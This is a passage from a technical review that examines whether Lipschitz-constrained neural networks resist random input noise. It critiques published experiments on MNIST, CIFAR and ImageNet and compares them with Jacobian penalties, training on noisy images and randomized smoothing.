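*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* revisited this comparison in 2025 with a method called Lip-Loop, which changes variables so that the solver can also adjust the λᵢ during training. On MNIST, Lip-Loop reached a Lipschitz bound of 9.8 with 97.1% clean accuracy. The method of Pauli and colleagues reached 13.2 with 96.3%, and an ordinary network reached 140.6 with 96.5%.

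Averaged over ten trials, Lip-Loop had the highest accuracy at every level of Gaussian noise. The trials seem to be different draws of the noise for one trained network, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The results again appear only as a graph, so it is hard to tell how much Lip-Loop's lead over the ordinary network grew from 0.6 points on clean digits.

The same work proposes RS-LMI, a faster variant with a reported bound of 10.3. Its constraint tests each weight matrix only within a small random subspace, which can miss the direction the matrix stretches most, so the reported bound may be too low to count as a guarantee.

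### Five ways of training compared

Johansson and colleagues compared four penalties with no penalty at all:

- Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the squared spectral norm of each weight matrix;
- the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image, which is the local slope;
- the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian;
- ordinary weight decay.

Writing out the Jacobian of a large network takes a lot of computation, so they estimate its spectral norm by power iteration. They record which ReLU units are on for a given image, send a random vector forward through the network with that on/off pattern fixed and the biases removed, then send the result back. One forward and backward pass was accurate enough. They call the penalty "exact" because it targets the local slope itself instead of an upper bound on it.

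The noise experiments used small convolutional networks on FashionMNIST and on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format. For each penalty, the settings with the lowest average loss over five runs were chosen.

| Penalty | Clean accuracy, KMNIST | Clean accuracy, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the Jacobian | 96.61% | 91.10% |
| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 96.39% | 91.00% |
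| Spectral norm of each layer | 95.72% | 90.66% |
| Weight decay | 95.58% | 90.64% |
| None | 94.36% | 90.35% |

Johansson and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every pixel, clipped the result to between 0 and 1, and measured how far each network's accuracy fell below its accuracy on clean images. They found no large difference between the training methods on either data set.

Networks that lose the same amount of accuracy under noise can still make different numbers of errors. On KMNIST, the network trained with the exact penalty would keep its lead of about 2.3 points over the unpenalised one. The penalties may well have reduced errors under noise, but by improving accuracy in general rather than by making the networks less sensitive to noise.

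This experiment handles noise and repeated runs more carefully than the other small-network experiments. Its main gap is that the main text gives no Lipschitz bound or average slope for each trained network. The settings were the ones that gave the lowest clean loss, so some of the penalties may have been mild. The result is therefore good evidence that penalties tuned for clean performance add little protection against noise on these data, but weak evidence about networks with a strict bound.

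The same networks did differ under adversarial attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 32/255. On KMNIST, the exact penalty gave the best protection against two gradient-based attacks, but every penalty except weight decay came first for some combination of data set and attack.

Johansson and colleagues also estimated each test image's distance to the decision boundary. They sampled random points on spheres of different sizes around the image and looked for the smallest sphere on which the network gave some point a different label. On FashionMNIST, the two Jacobian penalties gave the largest distances on average. On KMNIST, all four penalties gave similar distances, yet weight decay gave poor protection against attacks. They conclude that a larger region of unchanged labels around an image does not guarantee better resistance to attack.

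Their way of measuring distance may explain some of this. For a flat boundary in 784 dimensions, even the best of 1,000 random directions typically reaches the boundary at about nine times the shortest distance. The measured distances therefore describe rare label flips under random perturbations, which an attack doesn't depend on.

### House prices and the product of the norms

In *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks*, Couellan (2019) argues that capping the norm of each layer is stricter than capping the product of the norms. In a network with one weight in each of two layers, separate caps of 1 rule out the weights 4 and 0.25, but a cap of 1 on their product allows them. Couellan suggests that this freedom lets a network represent more complex functions for the same Lipschitz bound.

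A ReLU network can represent the same functions whether the product of its layers' norms is limited to 1 or each norm is. For example, 0.25 · ReLU(4x) equals ReLU(x), which needs only weights of 1 and 1. If the product of the norms is at most 1, rescaling the layers and their biases can bring every norm to 1 or less without changing the output. The two constraints can still produce different trained networks because they change the path that gradient descent takes.

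Couellan tested the idea on the Boston housing data, where a network predicts house prices from features of each district. In classification, an output can shift within a margin without changing the predicted class. Regression has no such margin, so a small Lipschitz constant should have a more direct effect on the error. Couellan trained a network with three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units on four fifths of the data, without noise.

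Couellan multiplied each feature's range by a noise level η of up to 0.6 and by a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then added the result to the feature, so the noise was never negative. At η = 0.6, every feature rises by 30% of its range on average. For any η, the average shift accounts for three quarters of the noise's mean squared length, so the experiment mostly tests inputs whose features are all shifted upward.

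| Training, from lowest to highest test error | Bound listed |
|---|---|
| Penalty on the product of the norms | 12.31 |
| Penalty on each layer's norm | 13.52 |
| Cap on the size of the weights | 7.66 |
| No penalty | 10.01 |

The product penalty gave the lowest error at every noise level, including zero, and Couellan concludes that it makes the network the most robust. The listed bounds don't support that explanation, because the network trained with this penalty has a larger bound than the unpenalised one, and the network with the smallest bound ranked third in accuracy under noise.

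The bounds also seem to omit the output layer, since a network with three hidden layers has four weight matrices and Couellan lists norms for only three. Including the fourth could change the order of the networks' bounds. Even a complete layer-wise bound could rank the networks wrongly, as the stack of absolute-value networks showed.

The experiment neither supports nor refutes the idea that a smaller constant makes a network more robust. The product penalty also gave the lowest training error, and a better fit to the data would explain its lead without any change in sensitivity.

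### A built-in bound of 5

Barbara, Revay and colleagues (2023) report the largest benefit in *RobustNeuralNetworks.jl*, which introduces a software package for bounded networks. They built an MNIST classifier from the Sandwich construction, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units and a guaranteed Lipschitz bound of 5. They compared it with an ordinary network of the same shape, trained with the same loop. Clean accuracy was 97.6% for the bounded network and 96.9% for the ordinary one.

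They then added uniform noise between −ε and ε to every pixel, at ten values of ε from 0 to 200/255. The ordinary network lost accuracy quickly as ε increased. They report that the bounded network kept its accuracy even when ε was almost 80% of the full pixel range.

At that level the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45 and a typical length of 12.7. In a weighted sum over hundreds of pixels, it has nearly the same effect as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.45. With L = 5, a certified radius of 12.7 would require a margin of about 90, so no certificate covers a disturbance this long. The network's stability must come from how its learned function behaves in the directions that random noise takes.

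A lead of 0.7 points on clean digits is too small to explain the difference, so the bounded network resisted this noise better. It is less certain that the bound was the cause. Barbara and colleagues trained only one network of each kind for the demonstration and did not measure the ordinary network's Lipschitz constant. The Sandwich construction also changes how each training step moves the weights, which could affect the result even if the bound were very loose. Training the same construction with bounds of 5, 50 and 500 would help separate these explanations.

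The code doesn't clip the noisy pixels. At the highest noise level, clipping would have brightened the black background by about 0.2 on average. The experiments didn't test either network on this systematic change.

The result is also hard to reconcile with that of Pauli and colleagues, who used uniform noise on the same digits and had a similar bound of 8.74, but reported an advantage only when the noise was narrow. The two experiments differ in activation function, depth, pooling and training method, and no published test has varied these one at a time.

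### A baseline from an ordinary network

In June 2026, Levene and Harris published a way to measure robustness to Gaussian noise that needs only a network's outputs. They applied it to ordinary networks and did not examine Lipschitz bounds, so their study doesn't test whether such bounds make networks more robust to noise. Their results do provide a baseline for evaluating bounded networks.

The experiments on classifiers use the Brier score, which is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a list that has 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, averaged over the test inputs. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. At each noise level, the noise is drawn many times to find a limit that the score stays within in 95% of draws.

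The MNIST network had three hidden layers of ReLU units. On 1,000 test digits, its accuracy was 97.9% and its Brier score was 0.0137. With noise in every pixel, the 95% limit on the Brier score reached twice the clean Brier score at σ ≈ 0.15. When each pixel was disturbed with a probability of one quarter, the limit reached that level at σ ≈ 0.46. With noise in every pixel at σ = 1, the limit is about 0.40 according to the fitted curve, little better than the 0.45 from giving every digit a probability of one tenth.

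These noise levels are in units of each pixel's standard deviation. A pixel value between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so σ = 0.15 means at most 0.08 on the ordinary pixel scale. Pixels that are always black receive no noise.

Comparing a bounded network with an ordinary one on this measure would take care, because Levene and Harris divide the noisy score by the clean score, which favours networks with poor clean scores. If noise raises one network's Brier score from 0.05 to 0.08 and another's from 0.01 to 0.03, the first has the smaller ratio, 1.6 against 3, but its predictions are worse both with and without noise. A tight Lipschitz bound can keep a network's probabilities far from 0 and 1, which raises its clean score even when its labels are right.

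### Corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark would allow a test on larger networks, with ready-made noisy images for ImageNet (ImageNet-C) and CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10-C). But research from 2025 and 2026 appears to include no results for 1-Lipschitz networks on the Gaussian-noise images.

One reason is the field's choice of metric. Brau and colleagues describe accuracy under worst-case perturbations as the standard metric throughout the literature. For LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues mainly report clean accuracy, certified accuracy and parameter count.

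*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* also tests BRONet against attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy falls from 81.6% to 68.8% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 2/255, and to 21.0% when the limit is 8/255. Perturbations within the larger limit have length at most 1.74, about a third of the typical length of Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1. But the attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation, while the noise has a random direction, so the 21.0% can't be used to estimate accuracy under that noise.

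The missing test would take little compute because it requires no new training. It would be reasonably fair on CIFAR-10, where the best LipNeXt labels 92.7% of clean images correctly. On ImageNet, the 19-point accuracy gap between LipNeXt and an ordinary ResNet-50 would make the comparison much harder to interpret.

*Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a closely related experiment, which tested ResNeXt-101, a deep residual network, on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. One version was trained with singular-value bounding, which keeps the singular values of each weight matrix near 1, and with a related limit on batch normalisation. It was more accurate on the corrupted images than the ordinary version, and remained so as the corruption became more severe.

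Each of those results is an average over fifteen types of corruption, so an improvement on blur or fog could hide a loss on Gaussian noise. The network is also not 1-Lipschitz. Even with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in every layer, the bound across its 33 residual blocks is 2³³, or more than eight billion.

*Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) tested CIFAR-10 networks under Gaussian noise at levels from 0 to 0.5. The training loss adds a penalty whenever an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant exceeds a target. Training also uses copies of the images with Gaussian noise added, so the results combine the effects of a smaller Lipschitz constant and of training on noisy images.

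### The experiments side by side

None of these experiments meets all five conditions for a fair test.

| Study | Data set | Network | Constraint | Noise | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauli and colleagues | MNIST | One hidden layer, 50 tanh units | Semidefinite penalty; bound 8.74 | Gaussian and uniform | More accurate at low noise levels | No repeated training runs mentioned |
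| *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* | MNIST | Feed-forward network | Lip-Loop; bound 9.8 | Gaussian | Most accurate at every level | Size of the gain shown only in a graph |
| Johansson and colleagues | KMNIST, FashionMNIST | Small convolutional network | Four penalties, no fixed bound | Gaussian, clipped | No large difference in accuracy lost | No constant for each network |
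| Couellan | Boston housing | Three hidden layers, 20 ReLU units each | Penalty on the product of norms; bound 12.31 | Uniform, never negative | Lowest prediction error | Larger listed bound than with no penalty |
| Barbara and colleagues | MNIST | Two hidden layers, 64 ReLU units each | Built-in bound of 5 | Uniform, not clipped | Accuracy held up to ε ≈ 0.8 | One pair of networks; ordinary network's constant unknown |
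| Levene and Harris | MNIST | Three hidden layers, ReLU | None | Gaussian, scaled to each pixel | Limit on Brier score doubles at σ ≈ 0.15 | No bounded network |
| *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks* | ImageNet-C | ResNeXt-101 | Singular values near 1 | Average of 15 corruptions | More accurate at all severities | No separate result for Gaussian noise |

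## Penalising local slope, training on noise and averaging over noise

Three methods can make a network more robust to noise without bounding any of its layers. The first penalises the local slope at the training images, the second adds noise to those images during training, and the third, applied after training, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. These methods act on the whole network near inputs it is likely to receive, whereas the layer-wise bound limits every layer in every direction, including directions in which realistic inputs do not vary.

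### A penalty on the Jacobian

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, add the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian to the training loss, averaged over the images in each batch:

loss + (λ/2) · average of ‖J(x)‖²_F.

As shown earlier, this norm determines how far small Gaussian noise moves the scores, so the penalty targets that movement directly. The norm also reflects any cancellation between layers at those images. The penalty does not constrain the slope elsewhere, and it provides no certificate.

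The Jacobian has one row per class. Standard software can compute any weighted sum of the rows in one backward pass through the network, so the exact norm takes C passes for C classes, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random vector v of length 1 with one coordinate per class. On average over v,

‖J‖²_F = C · E‖vJ‖²,

so a single pass gives an unbiased estimate. (One formula in the paper omits the factor C, but the algorithm includes it.) In the two-layer network from earlier, the Jacobian at (0.65, 0.6) has rows (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and its squared norm is 8.5. The draw v = (1, 1)/√2 gives an estimate of 16, and v = (1, −1)/√2 gives 1. These two average to 8.5.

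An estimate from one random vector is therefore crude, with a standard deviation that can be as much as 1.2 times the true value when there are ten classes. Averaging over a batch of 100 images reduces this to roughly 12% of the true value. In tests on MNIST, using one random vector per image worked almost as well as computing the exact norm, and training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty.

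Hoffman and colleagues compared the penalty with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. These are averages over five runs, for small convolutional networks:

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
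| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |

On MNIST, the penalty reduced the norm about 30-fold with no loss of accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the network's margins must have grown, but dividing the ordinary network's scores by 30 would have reduced the norm just as much without moving the boundary. They also measured how far an image must move before the network mislabels it, which is better evidence. They could typically double that distance with little loss of clean accuracy.

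They also added Gaussian noise to the test images and clipped the pixels to the valid range. On MNIST, the network with the Jacobian penalty was the most accurate under this noise, although the accuracies appear only in a graph. The comparison is biased towards the penalty, because they chose its weight, λ = 0.01, partly for its performance under this kind of noise, while weight decay and dropout kept standard settings. But the penalty's advantage persisted on CIFAR-10, where they did not retune λ.

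On ImageNet, however, Hoffman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 once at each of several penalty weights and saw better resistance to attacks but no visible improvement under Gaussian noise. They suggest that the network was already robust to such noise. Another possibility is that the noise moves inputs too far for the penalty to help, because the penalty controls the slope only at the clean image. At σ = 0.1, the noise moves an ImageNet input a Euclidean distance of about 39.

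Johansson and colleagues also tested this penalty and found no effect, though they may have applied it too weakly. Together, the two studies suggest that a strong enough slope penalty can reduce errors caused by noise on small images, but they give no reason to expect the same on large photographs.

Penalising the full network's Jacobian still seems better than penalising each layer's. According to Hoffman and colleagues, researchers proposed the full penalty in 2014 but penalised each layer's Jacobian instead to save computation. Hoffman and colleagues add that later papers reported lower clean accuracy and little gain in robustness. A layer-wise penalty can shrink matrices whose product is harmless, such as the earlier pair of diagonal matrices that multiplied to the identity.

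### Why training on noise resembles a slope penalty

Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that adding a little noise to the training inputs is approximately the same as penalising slope. Take a network with one output f(x), a target y and the squared loss (f(x) − y)². For small noise η,

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + g·η + ½ηᵀHη,

where g is the gradient of f and H is its matrix of second derivatives. Subtract y, square, and average over the noise. The average of g·η is zero, the average of (g·η)² is σ²‖g‖², and the average of ηᵀHη is σ² times the trace of H (the sum of its diagonal entries). Up to terms of order σ²,

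E[(f(x + η) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖g‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) · tr H.

The middle term penalises slope. The last term is zero where f is linear, and it averages to zero if the network's errors at each input average to zero. Otherwise it can be negative and reward strong curvature, as Rifai, Glorot and colleagues warn in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (2011).

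On MNIST, Rifai and colleagues found that training with noise and penalising the Jacobian reduced the error on clean digits by nearly the same amount. The error was 1.82% for an ordinary network, 1.33% with noise, 1.31% with the penalty and 1.19% with both.

A smaller slope doesn't always mean fewer errors. If we fit the line f(x) = wx to the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and use its sign as the label, the best w without noise is 1. With noise at σ = 0.5, training minimises (w − 1)² + 0.25w², and the best w is 0.8. The slope has fallen by a fifth, but the boundary is still at zero, so noise causes as many errors as before.

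Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy instead of squared loss. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, derive the corresponding penalty as σ²/2 times the trace of the loss's second derivatives. They call it a curvature penalty and contrast it with a Jacobian penalty, but it too contains the slope. With two classes, and where the margin M of the true class is linear, the penalty becomes

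(σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖∇M‖²,

where p is the softmax probability of the true class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the boundary and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Training on slight noise therefore penalises the slope of the margin, mainly at images close to the boundary, where noise is most likely to change the label. The Frobenius penalty gives every image the same weight, and it also penalises movements that raise all the scores together and leave the label alone.

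These formulas all assume small noise. With larger noise, training minimises the average loss on noisy copies, which is closer to the error under noise than any slope is.

Wiemann and colleagues also analyse impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. This noise pushes an image towards grey on average, so the gradient's contribution to the average loss no longer cancels out. They describe the resulting term as Jacobian regularisation because the size of the gradient limits how large the term can be. However, the term can be negative, so training can reduce it by making the loss fall as the image moves towards grey, without making the gradient smaller.

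### Results of training on noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, showed how much careful tuning matters when training on Gaussian noise, which had given mixed results in earlier attempts. They started from a trained ResNet-50, added noise to half of each batch, left the other half clean, and tuned σ. This beat almost every earlier method on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions include blur and weather as well as noise. They then trained a small second network to generate the noise that most disrupted the classifier, and training the classifier on that noise improved the results further.

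Altering the training images remains a dominant approach to handling corrupted images, according to the literature review in *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). In July 2026, Wiemann and colleagues reported that noise works better when added in separate phases. They added noise to every image in one epoch out of every five and scaled down the weight updates during that epoch. This improved accuracy on clean and corrupted images for a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, and for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. The convolutional networks gained more from impulse noise, and the transformer gained more from Gaussian noise. Tight Lipschitz bounds, by contrast, have usually lowered clean accuracy on photographs.

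Robustness to one kind of noise may not extend to other corruptions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers fine-tuned on Gaussian noise improved on noisy images but hardly changed on blurred ones, while those fine-tuned on blur improved on blurred images but hardly changed on noisy ones. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites older work with the same finding and notes that fine-tuning models pretrained on large data sets can help with a wider range of corruptions. Rusak and colleagues attribute the failure in the older work to its training noise, which was much heavier than theirs. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that small amounts of noise helped convolutional networks but accuracy fell at higher intensities.

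This narrowness doesn't matter for errors under Gaussian noise, since the training and test noise are of the same kind. Any fair test of a Lipschitz bound must therefore compare it with ordinary training on noisy images, which takes little compute and is meant to reduce the same errors.

### A Lipschitz penalty that uses noise

That comparison is missing from *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity*, by Usama and Chang. For each training image x, they add noise η and compute the ratio

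k(x) = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖.

The loss includes a penalty of β · max(0, k(x) − T), where T is the target Lipschitz constant. The penalty therefore trains the network to give similar outputs for an image and its noisy copy, which is a form of training on noise even if the classification loss uses only clean images.

The ratio is also a poor estimate of a Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, a linear score's slope along a random direction is typically only about 1/55 of its maximum slope, so a ratio of 0.01 is compatible with a maximum slope of 0.55. Noise at σ = 0.25 moves the image by about 14 if the pixels run from 0 to 1, so the ratio measures an average change over a long distance.

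The noise level used in training had a large effect. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies for a ResNet-20 with T = 0.1 and β = 10:

| Training | Clean | Test noise σ = 0.3 | Test noise σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 38.3% | 18.0% |
| Penalty, training noise 0.05 | 93.0% | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Penalty, training noise 0.25 | 89.0% | 57.9% | 25.8% |
| Penalty, training noise 0.5 | 84.6% | 72.4% | 45.5% |

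With the Lipschitz target T held fixed, accuracy at σ = 0.3 rose by 30 points as the training noise increased. Changing T had no consistent effect. Usama and Chang report twelve pairs of networks, trained with noise of 0.05 or 0.25, that differ only in whether T was 0.01 or 0.1. The stricter target gave higher accuracy at σ = 0.3 in five of the twelve pairs.

The gains under noise are large, but the experiment can't show that a smaller Lipschitz constant caused them. The paper's theorem doesn't support that explanation either, because it assumes an output that is Lipschitz and takes only label values, and on a connected input space only a constant function meets both conditions.

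### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing changes how a program uses a network without changing the network's weights. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts from any classifier, called the base classifier. To label an input x, the program makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, runs the base classifier on every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The smoothed classifier is defined to return the label that the base classifier is most likely to give under this noise, and the program estimates that label from a finite sample.

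Let p_A be the probability of the winning label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed classifier's label. With σ = 0.25, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.32, and 99% and 1% give 0.58. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier. If these probabilities are the only information available, no larger radius is possible.

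In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) derive the same radius from a Lipschitz constant. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier assigns a particular label to a noisy copy of x. They prove that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier.

The proof bounds how fast p can change as x moves in a direction u. For a given p, the rate is largest when the base classifier assigns the label to exactly the noise draws that go furthest in the direction u. Those draws form a half-space. If x is inside the half-space at distance r from its edge, then p = Φ(r/σ). Therefore Φ⁻¹(p) = r/σ, which changes at a rate of 1/σ as x moves along u, and no other base classifier can make it change faster.

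The radius R then follows from the usual margin argument, with Φ⁻¹(p) as the score for each label. Each score has Lipschitz constant L = 1/σ, and the margin M is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), so R = M/(2L). With two labels, this is also the distance that Ford and colleagues calculated from the noise error by assuming a flat boundary. The smoothed classifier is guaranteed to keep its label within this distance, which is only an estimate for ordinary networks.

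The change of scale matters most when the vote is nearly unanimous. Salman and colleagues also show that p itself has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.80/σ, but since p cannot exceed 1, that bound never certifies a radius of more than 0.63σ. Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the radius it certifies does too.

### From accuracy under noise to a Lipschitz bound

Researchers usually use a small Lipschitz constant to argue that noise will cause few errors. Smoothing instead takes a base classifier that is consistent under noise and produces a classifier with a known Lipschitz bound, even if the base classifier is extremely steep.

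In the earlier example of a thin, steep slab near the image, a global Lipschitz bound certifies a radius of at most 1/4,000. But noise at σ = 0.1 changes the label so rarely that smoothing certifies a radius of about 0.32. That radius extends well beyond the slab because the vote over noisy copies also labels images inside the slab correctly.

However, smoothing doesn't always reduce errors under noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a two-class linear classifier, the smoothed and base classifiers are identical, so noise in the test images causes the same errors in both. For the earlier cone in 3,072 dimensions, the smoothed classifier performs worse than the base classifier, because its vote misclassifies even the clean image.

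The certificate doesn't cover typical test noise either. On ImageNet, noise at σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97, whereas the radii that smoothing certifies at that level are below 1. If a test image already contains noise of level s, the base classifier receives noise of level √(s² + σ²), and it must be accurate at this higher level for the vote to be right. The base classifier therefore needs training on noise, and Cohen and colleagues train theirs this way.

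Smoothing has done better than layer-wise bounds against adversarial perturbations of large images. On ImageNet at radius 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images in 2019, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. Their smoothed classifier also had higher clean accuracy, at 57%. At radius 0.5, Salman and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of smoothing from 49% to 56% by training on images perturbed to fool the smoothed classifier.

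These certificates take far more computation than a Lipschitz bound, which needs one pass through the network, and they have a small chance of being wrong. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the lower bound on p_A at a 0.1% risk of error is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ.

Smoothed classifiers are also sensitive to changes unlike their training noise. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022), in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, trained smoothed classifiers in three ways and tested them on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. The average certified radius fell by up to 54% under corruptions that vary slowly across the image, such as fog and frost. It fell much less under fine-grained corruptions, including Gaussian noise. They explain that natural images have little fine-grained content,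 so Gaussian noise changes that content most in relative terms, and training on it exposes the model to little broad change in brightness or contrast.

### Smoothing a bounded network

A Lipschitz bound can still help smoothing by making the probabilities easier to estimate. A program estimates them from a finite number of noise draws, so it must subtract a margin for sampling error before it certifies a radius. Delattre and colleagues point out, using the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, that the output of a base network with a small Lipschitz constant varies less between draws, so the margin can be smaller.

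This doesn't work for a plain count of votes. Each vote is 0 or 1, so if p is the probability of a 1, the variance is p(1 − p) however gently the scores change. Delattre and colleagues therefore average softer outputs, such as softmax probabilities, and calculate the allowance with a formula that includes the measured variance. With 10,000 samples and a 0.1% risk, the allowance is about 0.021 for a variance of 0.25 and about 0.006 for a variance of 0.01.

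They also combine the two Lipschitz bounds. If the base network's output for a class lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant L, averaging over noise gives a function whose constant is at most L and also at most 0.40/σ, half the 0.80/σ bound that Salman and colleagues proved. When σ makes the two bounds equal, the averaged function's true constant is at least 21% below both, which enlarges the certified radius by about 26%.

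Delattre and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small Sandwich network that had a built-in Lipschitz bound of 5 and was trained on noise. At radius 0.25, that bound certified 27.2% of images, the smoothing bound 28.2% and the combined bound 39.1%. But Cohen and colleagues certified 61% at the same radius by smoothing a larger network with no Lipschitz constraint, so the constraint seems to have lowered certified accuracy by more than the combined bound raised it.

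Their best results come from using the same idea differently. They took an existing system that removes noise with a diffusion model and classifies the result with a vision transformer, and for each image they chose the output scale that gave the largest certified radius. This raised certified accuracy at radius 1 on ImageNet from 51.6% to 53.9% without new training or a bound on the layers. Delattre (2025), in *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning*, brings this work together and adds a way to reduce computation by partitioning the classes.

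*SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) bounds the Lipschitz constant of only the first part of a network and smooths the rest. It passes the image through the first part, adds noise to the result, and takes a vote over the second part's answers. Suppose the vote stays the same when the second part's input changes by up to R, and the first part has a local Lipschitz constant L within distance γ of the image. The first part multiplies the length of any perturbation shorter than γ by at most L, so the label stays the same within a radius equal to the smaller of R/L and γ. If R = 0.5, L = 0.5 and γ = 1, the certified radius is 1.

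Splitting the network after the first layer was enough for SPLITZ to outperform several earlier methods on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy at radius 1 was 43.2%, against 39.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison and 22.0% for the original method of Cohen and colleagues. On MNIST at radius 2, it was 62.3%, against 48.3% for the best earlier method. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where SPLITZ was slightly behind at radius 1.5.

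The first part's small Lipschitz constant alone can't explain these gains. If the first part only halved every pixel value, L would be 0.5, but adding noise of level σ afterwards would be equivalent to adding noise of level 2σ to the image. The benefit must depend on which features the first part preserves and how well the second part classifies them under noise.

Zhong and Tandon's comparison also includes networks with orthogonal layers throughout, combined with ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, these certified more images than ordinary smoothing alone at radius 0.5 (45.9% against 43.0%) but fewer at radius 1 (19.2% against 22.0%). They also certified fewer on ImageNet at radius 2 (16.2% against 19.0%). Bounding every layer therefore gave no consistent advantage when smoothing already provided a Lipschitz bound.
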